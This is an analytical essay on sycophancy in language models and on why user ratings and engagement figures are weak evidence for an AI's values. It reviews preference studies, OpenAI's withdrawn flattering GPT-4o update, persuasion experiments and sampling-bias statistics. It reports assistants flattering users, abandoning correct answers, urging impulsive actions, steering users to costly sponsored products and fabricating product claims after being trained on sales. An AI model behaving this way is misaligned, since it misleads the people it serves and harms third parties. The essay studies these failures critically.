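The suspicion that people reward agreement is older than these experiments. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants and found that all of them tended to fit their answers to the user's views. For example, the assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure.

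To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference data from Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that a person preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, so their choices contained some of the information a developer would want.

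Most early research on sycophancy tested models without asking people what they thought of the results. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) noted that none of the studies it reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain now measure this. Since 2023, research has also moved from facts and opinions to the user's own conduct, where there is usually no known answer to check a response against.

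The assistants have also changed. In 2023, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions where a user challenged it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 newer models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. With no other information about the user, Claude 4.6 Opus gave in to about 0.2% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48%. The developers of these models probably all used human preference data in some form. If so, how they used it must matter a great deal.

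Bhattacharjee and colleagues also reexamined the preference data, because Sharma and colleagues had recorded whether an answer matched the user's views but not whether those views were correct, as they often are. A preference for agreement is a fault in the evidence only if it persists when the user is mistaken. If the woman had written that she was wrong to lie to her friend, for example, an assistant that agreed would not have been flattering her.

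So they had a model label the claims in each conversation as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and score each answer on a scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit endorsement (6). They applied this to conversations from three datasets:

- HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, who picked the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put questions to two models at once and vote for the answer they prefer.
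- Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries, who chose among four answers. Its designers wanted to study differences in people's values.

The table gives the lead of the more agreeable answers in each dataset, which is the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred minus the percentage in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

| Dataset | Who chose | Lead in all comparisons | Lead on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
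|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred more agreeable answers by a small margin. Excluding the many comparisons in which both answers were equally agreeable, they chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this lead comes from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as valid factual claims, where the lead was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, it was more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones by just 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. People also tended to reject answers that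 challenged a valid claim. These figures give little support to the view that people generally prefer flattery.

The results were quite different for moral claims on Chatbot Arena, which are the most relevant to revising a system's values. When the user's moral claim was invalid, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points, which means it won at least 62% of the comparisons that were not ties. If the more challenging answer is the right one in such cases, a vote for an answer is evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of at most 0.62, and would lower a 50% credence in the answer to about 38% or less. On contested moral claims, the more agreeable answer led by 19.6 points. Across all topics on Chatbot Arena, its lead also grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was.

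In the same dataset, the lead reversed to −3.5 points when users made an invalid claim but signalled they were open to correction. People who ask for criticism may be somewhat willing to reward it, which would make their ratings better evidence than those of people who have already made up their minds.

### Does the rater's role explain the difference?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because they put people in different roles. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for whichever answer they like, and may well be the person whose claim is in question. A Community Alignment annotator is paid, is unaffected by most of the conversation's consequences, and may be thinking more explicitly about values. On this account, the Arena voter is an interested party and the annotator is closer to a disinterested judge, so the gap between +23.4 and −2.3 is roughly what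 Rawls would have predicted.

The comparison doesn't isolate the rater's role because the datasets also differ in their topics, the raters' countries and languages, the models that wrote the answers, and the number of answers people chose from. Language is probably not the main reason for the difference in overall leads, since restricting Community Alignment to English left its overall lead at 0.7 points, but the other differences could still contribute.

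HH-RLHF doesn't fit the explanation neatly either. Its crowdworkers played the user, and overall they favored agreeable answers by the largest margin of the three. But on invalid moral claims the margin was only 3.4 points. Perhaps pretending to have written a message doesn't give someone a real stake in the reply. If so, it is puzzling that participants in the imagined quarrels, who had no real stake either, still preferred the reply that excused them. They did spend longer in the role and had to write to the other person, which may have made the quarrel feel more real.

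The moral figures are also less certain than the overall ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their overall analysis with two other models as graders, and the leads stayed positive in all three datasets. But any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time, and the researchers did not repeat the check separately for moral claims. They say only that each category contains more than 100 comparisons, so the −2.3 for Community Alignment is best read as no clear preference. They also labeled each conversation by its least valid claim, so some of the "invalid moral" conversations may combine a false factual claim with a reasonable moral one.

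The label itself is a deeper problem, because a model had to decide which moral claims were invalid. That is easy enough when a user plans to post fake reviews from several accounts, but much harder when a user thinks a tired person may cancel on a friend. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not extend to questions of advice or values that have no reference answer.

A cleaner test would not use the label. It would show the same pairs of answers to both people in a quarrel and to strangers who had read both accounts, then compare their choices. If the two people preferred opposite answers and the strangers mostly sided with one of them, the size of the disagreement would show how much of a rating comes from the rater's position in the quarrel.

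## Engagement figures and business incentives

Few users rate anything, but a company has data on whether each user comes back. It can use these figures to choose which version of a model to release, even if nobody trains on them directly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because of such figures, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

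OpenAI began to track usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this history in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the tracking was controversial at first because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

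That spring, engineers built many candidates for the next GPT-4o update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets a new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. A candidate called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

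HH combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says the changes also included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before launch, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. A member of the team told the Times that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, the trial users liked HH,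 and the company launched it. OpenAI later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday.

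It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed to this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit": training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI itself says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it calls this an early assessment. Settling the question would require training the same model without the thumbs data and comparing the two, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

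The evidence about selection is firmer. Whatever made HH flattering, users preferred it and returned more often, while a few people who examined its tone noticed the fault. But the people who got HH withdrawn were also users. They learned something from deployment that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* thanks them for speaking up. Their complaints were much better evidence than a return visit because they explained what was wrong and gave examples that anyone could check.

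Public criticism was less effective against milder flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from March called GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore continued to use a flattering model, though its flattery was too mild to attract ridicule.

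### Why people come back

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since few people keep using a product that never helps them, but they can also mean that the last answer failed. The woman who went to the beach might have ended the quarrel by evening if the assistant had persuaded her to tell her friend the truth and pay for the movers, and she would then have had nothing more to ask. If it instead tells her that a good friend would understand, the friend may stay angry, and the woman will be back the next day to ask how to answer the friend's messages.

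People may also return because they have come to depend on the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports a four-week trial that 981 people completed. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than others who had started with similar scores.

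In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial by amount of use and found that the heaviest users had the worst changes in dependence and socialising. They also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people rarely had emotional conversations with ChatGPT, but a small group of heavy users had them often.

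These are correlations, because the researchers assigned people a kind of chatbot but not an amount of use. Lonely people may simply have talked to it more. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with MIT, says the link between long daily use and worse outcomes isn't evidence that one causes the other. Participants also used the chatbot far less than some of the people in the Times investigation, who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with it, and the heaviest user about 28.

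Whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people become heavy users, a company can't take frequent visits as a sign that a user is doing well. But the direction of causation matters in an A/B test, which compares versions of a model rather than kinds of user. If the groups are similar, both will contain lonely people, and the company needs to know whether changes that bring people back more often also leave them worse off.

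The trial partly supports OpenAI on that question. Participants with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text, and their outcomes were no worse. This is evidence against the idea that anything that increases use must hurt people, but it doesn't prove that the extra minutes were harmless, because voice differs from text in other ways. Return visits are weak evidence because both good and bad changes can increase them.

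After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users later regret. If the woman loses her friend and wishes someone had warned her, her opinion a month later will be better evidence than her thumbs-up. But she might decide that the friend was petty and remain satisfied with the advice for years.

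### What operators ask for and what they measure

An operator such as a shop or an airline can, within the developer's limits, give its assistant a personality, restrict its topics and tell it which products to recommend. Models often follow such instructions even when doing so costs the user money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator.

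Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well such instructions work on people. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a Kindle title to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, which most participants didn't know. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of participants who used an ordinary search page that put those books near the top, and by 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot lowered its figure to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

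A shop running this chatbot would have seen sales of sponsored books nearly triple. Its customers would also have seemed happy, since people who used a chatbot rated the experience higher than people who used search. They were no more confident that the book suited them, but few shops would measure that. Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. So some customers cared about the sponsorship, which would not have been apparent from the sales figures, although most still kept their book and the harm from a mediocre e-book is small.

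Businesses choose measures that suit their goals. An airline might count bookings, a gym might count members talked out of cancelling, and a help desk might count how quickly it closes complaints. These figures are often more accurate than ratings, because a booking either happened or didn't. But they don't show whether a traveller would have preferred the cheaper flight or whether a member can afford the gym. The operator also has a stake in the results and chooses which ones to record.

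### Training a model to win customers

An operator's instructions can stop affecting a model once the operator removes them, but training the model on sales may make the habit part of the model itself. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in a simulation with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each text, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different biographies who each picked a favourite.

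El and Zou trained each model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what audience members thought of each version. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for various faults. The table gives the share of texts with each fault before and after training with the variant.

| Task and fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
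|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the product description for a watch case didn't mention its material, and the trained model advertised it as soft, flexible silicone. The simulated customers couldn't object to this claim because they never handled the product.

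The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. Qwen's reported 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

Success with the audience was also only weakly related to misleading content. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the original model only 50.5% of the time, yet misrepresentation rose by 40%. Llama's social media posts won 52.4% of the time and contained less disinformation than before. Some of the drift may therefore come from the training itself rather than from what the audience rewarded. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election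 disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). That is close to the result with simulated customers, so the training made the pitches more persuasive. The result doesn't show that people reward false claims, since few of the pitches contained any. El and Zou accept that real users might know enough to punish fabrication. A buyer who receives a plastic watch case can send it back, and a shop that counted returns would have a better signal than one that counted only sales.

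The experiment suggests, on a small scale, that training a model on sales can make it less honest even when nobody asks for that. Safeguards against this are uneven. OpenAI's training service rejected the election texts when El and Zou tried to train one of the company's models on them, but they found no comparable block on optimising for sales or social media engagement.

### Advertising in chatbots

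OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

So far the major platforms have kept ads separate from answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed their official documentation in May and found that the platforms mostly used clearly labelled sponsored units. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists "answer independence" among the company's principles, meaning that ads do not influence what ChatGPT says. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, which is consistent with that principle. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business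 Model* objects that users can't check whether training has subtly biased answers towards a product. That is a good reason for outside audits, but it isn't evidence that such bias exists.

Advertising gives a company an incentive to increase use even if advertisers have no influence on the answers. Each additional conversation with a user of the free version gives the company another place to show an ad. With a subscriber on a flat fee, the company pays for the additional computing and earns nothing extra, unless the conversation helps to keep the subscriber.

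Advertisers also want to know whether their ads work. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces more tools for measuring the effect of ads shown on ChatGPT, which by then reached 1.2 billion people a week. If an ad for a removal firm appeared below the conversation about the beach day, these tools might show whether the woman clicked on it or booked a van, but not whether she had told her friend the truth.

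### Do companies lose the users they harm?

One objection is that a company that harms its users will lose them, so engagement should track users' real interests in the long run, even if it doesn't in a two-week test. The withdrawal of HH supports this objection, because OpenAI acted within days and no regulator had to intervene.

The reply works in general only if users notice the harm. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of people reported any bias when the chatbot was openly trying to persuade them, and 15% did when it was instructed to hide its intent. Suspicious users can protect themselves quite easily, but users who trust the assistant have no reason to try. In *Just Ask for a Table*, one short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

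The harm also has to be common enough to affect the totals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They cite OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT made worse. But even if all of them had left, the number of users would have fallen by only 0.07%, which a company could easily miss among ordinary fluctuations. Lawsuits can make up for some of this because a court looks at what happened to one person, which can be invisible in an average. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits for wrongful death.

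Finally, the users at risk have to want to leave, and the reaction to GPT-4o's replacement suggests that some want to stay. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Commercial pressure now worked against a change that had made the product safer, and anyone at OpenAI who wanted the model to challenge users more would have had to make that case despite the usage figures. This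 doesn't show that OpenAI gave up any particular safeguard to reach the goal, and a company can attract users by making a product better.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o continued long after the company first backed down. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign's first nine days. In about 27%, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they described relying on it for work. Users also complained about losing the right to choose. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why committed users protested but not how many people agreed with them. OpenAI (2026) gave one indication of support when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT permanently on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some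 ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people set out to build their own versions. In October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), campaigners were asking OpenAI to release the model's parameters so that they could keep it.

It would be unfair to treat people attached to GPT-4o simply as victims of flattery. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and argues that a newer model may not replace what people had built up through long use. Wu concludes that companies should consider users' experience when they change or retire a model. That seems right, because users know better than anyone what they lost. But their affection for GPT-4o is weak evidence of whether it was right to agree with them so often.

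Wu also draws on research about switching costs, which gives another reason to be careful with retention figures. Someone who has spent a year learning to work with one model can't easily take those habits to a competitor, so they may stay with a product they no longer think is good for them.

OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o against the wishes of its most devoted users, which shows that a company doesn't have to do what such users want. But few people were using the model by then, so retiring it probably cost OpenAI little revenue. OpenAI also said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, and can still tell someone to apologise. The risk is that the usage figures would look much the same if it stopped doing so.

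Even if users noticed every harm to themselves and left because of it, the company would not lose customers over harm to other people. The woman's friend may well use ChatGPT too, but she could leave in protest only if she knew what it had told the woman.

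## Whose conversations and ratings are counted

The company never hears what many people, including the woman's friend, think of the chatbot's answer. Deployment feedback includes a person's moral opinion only if that person uses the product, brings it a moral question, reacts in a way the company records, and lets the company train on the result. People drop out at every step, and those who remain may hold different views from those who don't.

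### Who uses assistants, and for what

Most people of working age don't use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share who do at 17.8% worldwide. The share rose to 18.8% the next quarter, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

The people who do use ChatGPT have become more typical, though. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Use is still skewed towards younger people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) shows that people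 under 35 sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, although older users were gaining on them.

The age figures are counts of messages, which are probably the right unit for a sceptic to worry about, because someone who sends fifty messages a day has fifty chances to rate a reply. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users also fared worst.

Few conversations are openly about right and wrong. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them, while only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The 1.9% leaves out moral questions that come up under other topics, such as when a landlord wants help with a letter to a tenant, but it suggests that requests for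 advice about quarrels like the beach day are a small part of use.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *Values in the Wild*. They took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 (44%) in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. They then used a model to list the values that Claude and the user had expressed. The 44% includes subjective requests that aren't about morality, such as asking for a warmer cover letter. The most common values in Claude's answers were helpfulness (23.4% of these conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). The value users stated most often was authenticity (3.8%), which came up most in marketing copy, fiction and career materials.

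Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of these conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. It resisted strongly in 3.0%, typically when users wanted something explicit or harmful, such as hacking techniques. So if a developer collected ratings from conversations where the model firmly stood by a value, many of the raters would be people it had just refused to help. Their negative ratings would be poor evidence against the value.

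More useful ratings might come from the 6.6% of conversations in which Claude accepted the user's concern but suggested another way of seeing it. These conversations were disproportionately about mental health and relationships. An example would be a reply that sympathised with the woman's tiredness and then asked how her friend had managed.

### Who reacts, and whose data a company may use

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If ChatGPT users rated messages about relationships at the same rate, about one in 9,000 of all messages would be both about relationships and rated. A company with billions of messages would still get hundreds of thousands of such ratings. The main difficulty is that the company doesn't know how the occasions when people rate messages differ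 from those when they don't.

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied conversations that Claude users had rated, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential to do so appeared to rise. The researchers could not say why. The models had changed, but users' trust in AI or the mix of people giving feedback may have changed too.

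Developers can widen the sample by analyzing users' follow-up messages as well as their ratings. In the Cider Chat study, software could assess about 67% of conversations from the tone of these messages, while 2% contained a rating. The remaining third had only one message from the user. A user who wanted an excuse for something, got it in the first reply and closed the app would be in that third.

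Rules about permission exclude more people. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, so a shop's customers stay out of the training data unless the shop opts in. Individuals can also opt out, but rating a reply can bring that conversation back into the training data, as with the woman's thumbs-up.

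We can't tell from published figures whether people who opt out of training have different moral views, or at least ask different questions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual plans, and an earlier OpenAI release excluded everyone who had opted out of training, along with under-18s, deleted conversations and banned accounts.

### People with a stake and no vote

Even if every user rated every reply, the ratings would leave out people who are discussed in a conversation but aren't part of it. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a pattern in which the assistant gave firm verdicts on people who weren't there, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling the user what to do about the relationship. The people it labeled could not rate those replies. Severe potential for distortion of any kind was rare, at fewer than one conversation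 in a thousand, but it was more common when people discussed relationships.

Millions of conversations may include about as many people who were let down as people who cancelled, but their ratings don't cancel out, because they belong to different prompts. Suppose a woman goes to the beach instead of helping a friend move, and the friend has to pay for movers. If each describes this to a chatbot, the woman rewards a reply that excuses cancelling, and her friend rewards one that condemns it. A reward model can fit both sets of ratings by favouring replies that side with whoever is writing, and the assistant then tells each of them that she is right.

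People who don't use AI lack even the limited say that feedback gives users, although users' decisions affect them. For example, a manager may ask an AI assistant how to word a warning to an employee who has never used one.

Animals and people not yet born can't rate a chatbot's answers today. If a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of mice and the chatbot recommends glue traps, the rating will depend on whether the traps work and whether the user minds how they work. Many users care about animals, and someone asking about a limping dog would probably reject a callous answer, so the dog's interests have some influence through its owner. This protects dogs better than mice, and it may do least for people who will be alive in 2150, since no one rating an answer today is likely to meet them. Philosophers disagree about how much animals and future people matter. Anyone who thinks they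 matter little should have to argue for it, but a company that trains on ratings gives them no weight of their own even if no one has made that argument.

### Why more ratings don't help

A company might hope that sheer volume would make up for a skewed sample. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it often doesn't. The error in a sample's average is the product of three quantities:

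$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population who respond, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the population's opinions, which measures how much they vary. The correlation across the whole population between responding and the opinion being measured is $r$. If people who approve of an answer are exactly as likely to respond as people who don't, $r$ is zero. Random sampling keeps it very close to zero.

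A random sample of $n$ people has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2/n$. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{r^2}$$

Suppose a product has 100 million users, 1% of them rate a certain kind of moral advice, and $r$ is 0.05. The effective sample size is $(0.01/0.99) \times 400$, or about 4, so the million ratings are about as informative as four from users picked at random.

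Suppose users are evenly split over the advice. With these numbers, 1.5% of those who approve leave a rating and 0.5% of those who disapprove do, so the company sees 750,000 thumbs-ups and 250,000 thumbs-downs. It calculates 75% approval with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but that figure is 25 points too high. Meng summarizes this paradox as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If the product grew to a billion users with the same habits, the company would have ten million ratings, which would still be only as informative as about four from a random sample.

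A correlation of 0.05 is large here, because with 1% responding and opinion evenly split, $r$ cannot exceed about 0.1, the value it would reach if only people who approved responded. Meng estimated a weaker correlation, about −0.005, for people telling a large survey that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, were about as accurate as 400 random ones. If the chatbot's ratings had a correlation of that size, approvers would be only about 10% more likely to rate than disapprovers, and the company's figure would be off by 2.5 points, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

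Everything therefore depends on $r$, which a company cannot calculate from the ratings because everyone who appears in them responded. It would also have to find out what the silent users thought. Election forecasters eventually learn how people voted, and health officials could compare surveys with vaccination records. Meng, in *Data Quantity, Quality, and Privacy*, cites research from 2021 which found that large, unrepresentative surveys had significantly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. A company has no comparable record of how many users approve of an excuse.

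The formula describes a plain, unweighted average and assumes that each recorded opinion is accurate, which is doubtful for a click that might have meant "thanks". A reward model does more than average, since it generalises from many prompts. So "four" illustrates how unreliable a large volume of ratings can be, and is not an estimate for any real product. The correlation also varies with the question. Meng stresses that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, and the same ratings might measure quite well whether users find answers clear.

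If every user responded, $f$ would be 1 and the error would disappear. The company would then know exactly what its users thought of the advice, but not whether they were right.

### How a reward model settles disagreements

Users who do respond will often disagree, and a reward model has to turn their choices into one score for each answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the person is. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to one of the alternatives.

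This rule counts how often people prefer an answer but ignores how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading about the grant leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% twenty units better off. Including it helps by 3.2 units per user on average, but the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons. Under the usual formula for preferences, the reward model would score that answer about 1.4 points higher.

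The same thing could happen with the beach day. Most users lose nothing if an assistant treats pretending to be ill as harmless, but people with illnesses that others can't see may lose a lot, because invented illnesses make it harder for them to be believed. Even if they all rated the answer, other users would outvote them.

No algorithm can reliably fix this from the choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit, because a mild preference and a strong one produce the same click. They also showed that the usual method ranks answers correctly roughly when people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. They warned that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people who feel most strongly may be extremists.

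The Borda count, however, differs from simple majority rule and sometimes does better. Suppose people compare three replies to the woman: one comforts her, one gently tells her to own up, and one bluntly tells her to. Sixty per cent of raters prefer comfort, then the gentle reply, then the blunt one. The other 40 per cent prefer the gentle reply, then the blunt one, then comfort. The table shows how often each reply wins.

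| Reply | Against comfort | Against gentle | Against blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle reply comes first because nobody ranks it last, although most people prefer the comforting reply. If the developer had left out the blunt reply, the comforting one would have won 60 to 40. A developer using this seemingly reasonable method could therefore settle a moral question by accident when choosing which sample answers to show people.

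Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who like comfort falsely ranked the gentle reply last, its average would fall to 40% and comfort would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. A cruder case of manipulation came in March 2016, when Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch after users coordinated to make it post racist abuse. Tay repeated some of those posts on command, so the episode is stronger evidence about coordinated input than about learned values.

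### What reweighting can recover

Pollsters have long corrected skewed samples by giving some answers more weight than others, and AI companies could do the same. If people under 35 gave 60% of the ratings but made up 40% of the population a developer wanted to represent, it could count each of their ratings as two-thirds of a rating and each older person's as one and a half. It could also limit how much any heavy user's ratings count. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters, and they suggest balancing preference data by the kind of claim the user makes, so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. These sensible measures would probably correct some of the skew in today's feedback.

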